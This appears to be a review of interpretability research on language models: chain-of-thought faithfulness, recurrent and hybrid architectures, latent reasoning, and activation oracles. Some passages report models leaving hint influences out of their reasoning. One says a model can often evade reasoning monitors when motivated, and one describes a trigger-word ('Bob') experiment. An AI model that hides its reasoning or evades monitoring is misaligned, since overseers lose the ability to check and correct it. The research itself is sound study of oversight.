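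Zheng, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Lngram v2*, looked for meaning in the addresses instead of the stored vectors. Their memory converts the running vector into 128 codes, each with 16 possible values, and uses short sequences of codes to find entries. They tested it in a model that processes images and text, where some code values were associated with things people can name. When one code in the first memory layer had the value 10, the probability of a giraffe was 21.7%, compared with a baseline of 2.4%. The association is strong, but the label "giraffe" would still be wrong in almost four in five cases.

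Most of the meaning is in combinations of codes. Predictions from all 128 codes scored between 2 and 12 times as high as predictions from the single most useful code. The full set preserved 66% to 84% of what the same kind of test could recover from the running vector, measured as improvement over a baseline that used only facts such as an image's source. Zheng and colleagues found that about two thirds of the associations they could check held up on new images. These results are all correlations, so they don't show that changing a code would change what the model reports in an image.

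### Written reasoning

A model that reasons in writing can record an intermediate result and read it back later, because every token it writes becomes part of the input for the next one. People can read this text without decoding it, unlike a row in a lookup table, but the model may leave out something that influenced its answer. Some newer models reason in hidden vectors instead, which leaves no text to read.

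Researchers test for omissions by adding a hint to a question and selecting the cases where the hint influenced the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 such cases from reasoning models with downloadable weights. The table shows where the models mentioned the hint.

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
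| Reasoning omits the hint | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The reasoning mentioned the hint in about 88% of cases, and the final answer mentioned it in about 33%. Reading the reasoning therefore tells someone much more about what influenced these models than reading only the answer. But the study counted keywords that refer to the hint, so reasoning that claims to disregard the hint could count as a mention even though the hint did influence the answer.

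The result depends heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) rated the reasoning of open models as faithful in 69.7% of cases when a language model acted as judge, and in 82.6% when it used a method based partly on keyword patterns. For hints that tempt a model to agree with someone, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. Precise percentages for how often models omit an influence are therefore not very meaningful. However, every family of models acknowledged hints involving social pressure less often than hints involving rule-breaking.

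A complete account could also have no effect on the answer, if the model had computed the answer before it began to write. Wallat and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models relied heavily on their written reasoning for some tasks but produced it after reaching the answer for others. Counting mentions of a hint can't distinguish these cases, so researchers have to change the reasoning and check whether the answer changes.

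Training could also make written reasoning less informative. If developers penalise what a model writes, it may learn to leave things out without changing its behaviour. The attention penalty used by Pruthi and colleagues similarly hid the words their models relied on.

Google avoids training its models directly against the systems that monitor their reasoning, so that the reasoning stays useful for monitoring, according to a Google safety report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Gemini 4 Argon*. Mowshowitz's summary adds that Argon, the model the report assesses, produces readable reasoning by default but can often evade monitoring when it has a motive to. Evasion makes Argon worse at hard tasks, which suggests that it needs to write down useful steps to solve them. If so, its reasoning should be a better record on hard problems than on easy ones, where it can reach the answer without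 writing anything relevant.

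## Are new recurrent language models harder to inspect than transformers?

A transformer stores a key and a value for every token it has read, so its memory use grows with the text. The computation needed to compare each token with all the earlier ones grows with the square of the text's length. A recurrent state stays the same size, so the millionth token takes no more computation to process than the tenth. Developers have returned to recurrence mainly to reduce memory use and computation, and many current language models use recurrent layers in place of most of their attention layers. These layers update their hidden states by simpler arithmetic than an LSTM, so researchers can write their outputs as weighted sums over earlier words. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) still contrasts attention's maps from token to token with "opaque recurrent states".

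Mamba, RWKV and Gated DeltaNet are among the best-known new recurrent designs. Mamba is a state-space model, a type derived from equations for systems that change over time. Gated DeltaNet is a form of linear attention, which is roughly attention without softmax. An LSTM is slow to train because it has to finish one word before it starts the next. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) explain in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* that Mamba and RWKV avoid this because their updates are associative, which means the steps can be grouped in any way, as in addition, without changing the result. A computer can therefore process many parts of a training text at once.

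A fixed-size state cannot keep everything, so purely recurrent models struggle to copy exact details from earlier text. Enlarging the state brings diminishing returns, according to research cited in *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025). Hybrid models therefore keep some ordinary attention layers. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) lists Qwen3.5, Granite 4.0-H, Nemotron-H and Kimi Linear among the released hybrids. Qwen3.5 has one softmax attention layer for every three Gated DeltaNet layers. The Granite models in that study use softmax attention in only four of their 40 layers and Mamba-2 in the rest.

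### A recurrent state as a sum over words

Suppose that a layer turns each word into a key $k_t$, a value $v_t$ and a query $q_t$, as an attention head does, but stores only one matrix $S_t$:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

Here $v_t k_t^\top$ is a table of every entry of $v_t$ multiplied by every entry of $k_t$, and $o_t$ is the layer's output. If the matrix starts at zero, it is simply the sum of the tables for all the words so far. Multiplying that sum by the query gives

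$$o_t = \sum_{j \le t} v_j k_j^\top q_t = \sum_{j \le t} (k_j \cdot q_t)\, v_j$$

The recurrent model computes a weighted sum of the past words' values, where each weight is the dot product of that word's key with the current query. A transformer can't compress its past in this way because softmax takes the exponential of each dot product before summing, so it has to keep every key.

Most current designs also let old content fade. With a decay factor $\gamma_t$ between 0 and 1, which does the job of an LSTM's forget gate, the update becomes $S_t = \gamma_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$, and the weight on word $j$ is

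$$\gamma_{j+1}\,\gamma_{j+2} \cdots \gamma_t\,(k_j \cdot q_t)$$

Suppose the keys for "dull", "slow" and "film" in the phrase "dull slow film" are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.5, 0.5), and the query at "film" is (1, 0.2). Without decay, the weights are 1, 0.2 and −0.4. With a decay of 0.9 per word, they are 0.81, 0.18 and −0.4.

Unlike softmax weights, these weights don't sum to one (the total is 0.59), and one is negative, so the layer subtracts the value of "film". A heatmap would need a second colour for negative weights, and readers couldn't treat any weight as a share of a total. But all the weights can be small at once, as Engram's gates can, so the layer doesn't need an attention sink.

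The model multiplies the matrix by the query without computing these weights, so anyone who wants them has to reconstruct them afterwards. Words also interfere with one another in the matrix. If keys have 128 numbers, at most 128 keys can be at right angles to one another, so in a longer text a query aimed at one word also picks up parts of others. Gated DeltaNet reduces this interference by erasing some of what the matrix holds under a similar key before it writes a new word. The weight on an early word then depends on the keys of all the words after it.

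Lee, Levy and Zettlemoyer's recurrent additive network used a similar sum in 2017. It removes most of the nonlinear steps from an LSTM's update, so each entry of its state is a weighted sum of the same entry in the word inputs. Each word's weight is its input gate multiplied by all the later forget gates. These weights can't be negative, but every word has a separate one for each entry of the state. The gates also depend on the network's previous output, so, as with RETAIN, the formula doesn't explain the weights.

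### Implicit attention in Mamba

In *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024), Ali, Zimerman and Wolf applied the same kind of algebra to Mamba and showed that its state-space layer is a form of attention. They used the resulting weights to build explanation tools like those for transformers. But as *Evaluating protein binding interfaces with PUMBA* (2025) points out, a Mamba layer yields far more tables of weights than an attention head does, because each of its many channels has its own. This makes choosing a heatmap much harder. Mamba-2.8b has 5,120 channels in each of its 64 layers, whereas Llama 3.2 1B has 512 attention heads in all.

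The first formula also covered only part of the layer. It left out a short convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it ahead of the state, and a gate, which multiplies the result afterwards. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) adds these steps and extends the method to RWKV and Griffin. It acknowledges Jain and Wallace's title, "Attention is not Explanation", but argues that explanations of transformers rely heavily on attention anyway. That is a reason to want the same tools for Mamba, but it doesn't show that Mamba's implicit attention weights are faithful.

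One reason to doubt the formula is that Mamba's decay depends on the current word, so deleting a word also changes the weights on every word before it. The formula holds those weights fixed, as RETAIN's did for hospital visits. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), a paper on image models, notes that few studies have examined explanations of Mamba thoroughly. It also reports earlier work that traced difficulties to the gates, the activation function and the state-space step itself.

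A natural way to test whether a link between two words matters is to block it and see whether the answer changes. In a transformer, this only requires setting an attention weight to zero. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, found this difficult in Mamba because the convolution and the nonlinear step after it blend tokens together. Instead, they replaced what a token passes on with an average value, which blocks its information from reaching all later tokens at once.

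The experiment covered 700 facts and blocked information from chosen words in ten neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking the words outside the subject, which specify the relation (such as "professionally played"), lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 50% in the early-middle layers. Blocking the subject's name had a strong effect in the early layers and another in layers 43 to 48. These results show roughly when the model moves information out of a word, but they don't validate any single implicit weight, because all the words in between lose the information too.

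### Which transformer tools carry over

Tools that don't rely on attention weights transferred more easily. Sen Sharma and colleagues gave Mamba-2.8b the prompt "Michael Jordan professionally played", then ran it again with Pelé in place of Jordan. They copied one internal vector at a time from the first run into the second and measured how much of the probability of "basketball" each copy restored. The vectors that mattered were at the end of the name in the early and middle layers, and at the end of the prompt in the later ones. Earlier studies had found the same pattern in transformers. The team suspects that the pattern appears in both because they process text from left to right, so the end of a name is the first point at which they can identify the person.

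In the transformer Pythia-2.8b, the feed-forward networks have their effect at the name and not at the end of the prompt, but no component of Mamba specialises in this way. A small change to one matrix could still insert false facts into Mamba, and this worked across a range of early to middle layers.

Paulo and colleagues tested other methods on Mamba and RWKV. In one experiment, they trained models to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained simple linear classifiers called probes on easy questions without Bob, and checked whether the probes could find the right answer inside the model on hard questions with Bob. They also used the probes' outputs from all layers to try to flag the hard Bob questions as unusual. The table compares Mamba with transformers of similar size, Pythia in the first row and BTLM in the others. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation,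 and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

| Test | Mamba, 2.8 billion parameters | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Factual relations that a linear formula mostly reproduces | 10 of 26 | 11 of 26 |
| Largest change in the probability of a behaviour from steering | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Finding the right answer with a logistic probe (AUC) | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Detecting Bob questions from the same probes (AUC) | 0.79 | 0.84 |

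The two architectures were about equally readable in probe scores averaged over eleven tasks. On two of these tasks, modular arithmetic and squaring, the probes performed close to chance in both models.

However, nearly all of these tests read or change the running vector at a token, which both Mamba and transformers have. They provide little evidence about the recurrent state, the part that was supposed to be opaque. Similarly, *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that groups of dimensions found with a sparse autoencoder matched the task much better than groups tied to the state-space mechanism (0.87 against 0.50 on the paper's scale).

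In one experiment, Paulo and colleagues intervened on RWKV's state. They took the state after an instruction to use French, subtracted the state after an instruction to write in English, and added half the difference to the model's state just before it answered "Tell me a story about dogs". The model wrote the story in French. So a direction in the state can carry an instruction, although the researchers had to know in advance which instruction to look for.

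### Hybrids that look things up

Two studies from autumn 2026 show that a hybrid's recurrent layers matter more than they would if only its attention layers could retrieve information from the text. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) had tested that hypothesis, which would justify reading the few attention layers and ignoring the rest.

Zeng and colleagues gave hybrid models a list of eight pairs, such as "cherry=steel, mango=wood", and asked for the value of one word. In Qwen3.5-9B, the ability to answer first appears at layer 19, a softmax layer. This layer puts 0.83 of the last prompt token's attention on the right pair. A heatmap of that attention would therefore look like a good explanation of the answer.

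The team then took two prompts with the same list but different questions. They copied the output of the three recurrent layers just before layer 19, at the last token only, from the first prompt into the second. In 99 of 100 cases the model answered the first prompt's question, and the attention moved to the matching pair. Copying the output of any other recurrent block had no effect. So the heatmap correctly shows which pair the attention layer read, but the recurrent layers determined the choice. The weights of induction heads have the same limitation, but in a hybrid the missing part of the explanation lies in recurrent layers, which have no heatmap.

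Removing those three recurrent layers' output reduced attention on the right pair from 0.83 to 0.06, but the model still answered every question correctly because later attention layers compensated. In smaller models they did not, and accuracy fell to 0.13 in Qwen3.5-0.8B and to zero in Granite 4.0-1B. Zeng and colleagues also replaced the corresponding layers in Granite with Qwen's, which restored accuracy to between 0.92 and 0.94 without further training of either model. The two families were trained separately and use different recurrent designs, so this suggests that they build their queries similarly. But the task is artificial, with one-token keys and values, and ordinary questions rarely name the exact word to look up.

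In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) used questions that need two steps. For example, given that the ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden, a model has to work out "Alice" before it can say where the ball is. To see what the model carries between the steps, they copied its vector at the last token from one story into another. In one pair, Alice was in the office in the first story and in the garden in the second. The copied vector should push the model towards "office" if it held the finished answer, and towards "garden" if it held only "Alice". They used a third place to test whether the vector held the position of the fact in the list.

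In Nemotron-H, the vector mostly acted as "Alice" until the last attention layer and as "office" afterwards. Attention layers accounted for 95% of the conversion, although they are only four of the 28 layers that mix information between tokens. After the last attention layer, linear probes could still find the key "Alice" in the vector, even though the model could no longer use it to look anything up. Someone relying on the probes alone would have wrongly concluded that the model was still using "Alice".

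Retrieval sometimes continued after the last attention layer. Kale and colleagues wrote a different fact into the memory of the recurrent layers that follow it, and in four of seven hybrids the answer shifted towards that fact, with its odds rising by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7. These effects are modest, and neither architecture nor training explains which hybrids show them. But they mean that a hybrid's attention weights can omit a source that affected the answer, and only testing a given model can rule this out.

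### Reasoning in hidden vectors

Some models use recurrence to do more computation before answering, not to save memory. They feed a hidden vector back into themselves instead of writing out a step in words. Hao and colleagues at Meta described one such model, Coconut, in 2024. It uses the vector from its last layer as the next input, in place of a token.

To see what such a vector contained, they passed it through the model's output layer and looked at the most probable tokens. The problem was to find how many metres someone runs in a week if they do three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The top tokens included "180" and "9", which are the metres per session and the number of sprints per week. Either is a sensible step towards the answer, 540. We can't tell from one example how often this method works, and a vector that resembles "180" may also hold information that no word in the vocabulary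 expresses.

Geiping and colleagues (2025) trained a model that runs the same group of layers many times for each token. They plotted how each token's vector changed from one round to the next. For many tokens it settled at a fixed point, and for some, including numbers in arithmetic problems, it moved in orbits. Researchers had already found these shapes in small recurrent classifiers, where the simple task helped them work out what the shapes meant. The shapes are harder to interpret in a general language model because it isn't limited to one simple task.

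Ordinary transformers also do part of their reasoning without writing it down, and newer ones do more of it this way. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey gives this as a reason for Anthropic's team to work more on monitoring a model's internal activity directly.

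### Translating activations into text

The newest tools for this produce descriptions in ordinary language. *LatentQA* trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations, the vectors it computes internally. Researchers call such a model an activation oracle. To train one, they need activations for which they already know the right answer, for example because it was in the prompt.

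An oracle might recover the prompt from the activations and then answer from the prompt alone, without revealing anything about how the other model used it. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested this by giving the describing model only the input text. On some tasks it did as well as it had with the activations, so good scores on those tasks are not evidence that a description is faithful.

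An oracle's stated confidence is also a poor guide to whether its answer is right. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, asked four oracles to name a secret word that training had put into a model but that never appeared in its output, and found their stated confidence useless. Asking the same question twenty times and counting how often the answers agreed worked much better.

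Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for known answers. They train one copy of a model to describe an activation $h$ in words, and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Their measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

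where $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt activation and $\bar{h}$ the average one. It is 0 if the text is no better than a guess at the average and 1 if the text preserves everything. The autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8, so a fifth to two fifths of the variation never makes it into the words.

The team tested some descriptions by changing them. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, turned both versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's running vector. In about half of the attempts, the couplet no longer ended in "rabbit", and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house". This result supports the description's main theme, and work on heatmaps usually lacked this kind of intervention.

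In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum, and the model gave the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had computed 491 beforehand and attended back to that instead of the tool's result. A separate method confirmed the earlier computation, but showed that the model attended to both numbers, and more strongly to its own.

The descriptions often contain false details, such as quotations that appear nowhere in the text. Broad themes and claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more reliable. But the researchers could check only claims about the input, and had no comparable way to measure how often the descriptions are wrong about the model's reasoning. They suggest using the descriptions to form hypotheses and testing those by other methods. This fits the current priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, which,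 Lindsey reports, has moved from trying to understand networks fully towards research likely to help safety work within 18 months.

The Jacobian lens is a simpler method that avoids invented sentences by producing only a list of words. It uses averaged gradients to map a vector in the middle of the model to the words that vector makes more likely later. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a version that discards the noisiest gradients and more reliably finds the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning. They present this as an early result.

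These tools can suggest what a vector is about, whereas an attention weight shows only how much of the vector a head takes. This weakens the old contrast between readable weights and unreadable states. So far, though, the tools mainly help with inspecting transformers. Natural language autoencoders translate the running vector at a single token, not the memory that a recurrent layer carries forward. In a hybrid, they might reveal "Alice" when the running vector carries it to an attention layer, but they would miss a fact that stays in recurrent memory until a later layer reads it. Recurrent memory is also much larger than the running vector, with about 82,000 numbers per layer in Mamba-2.8b compared with 2,560.
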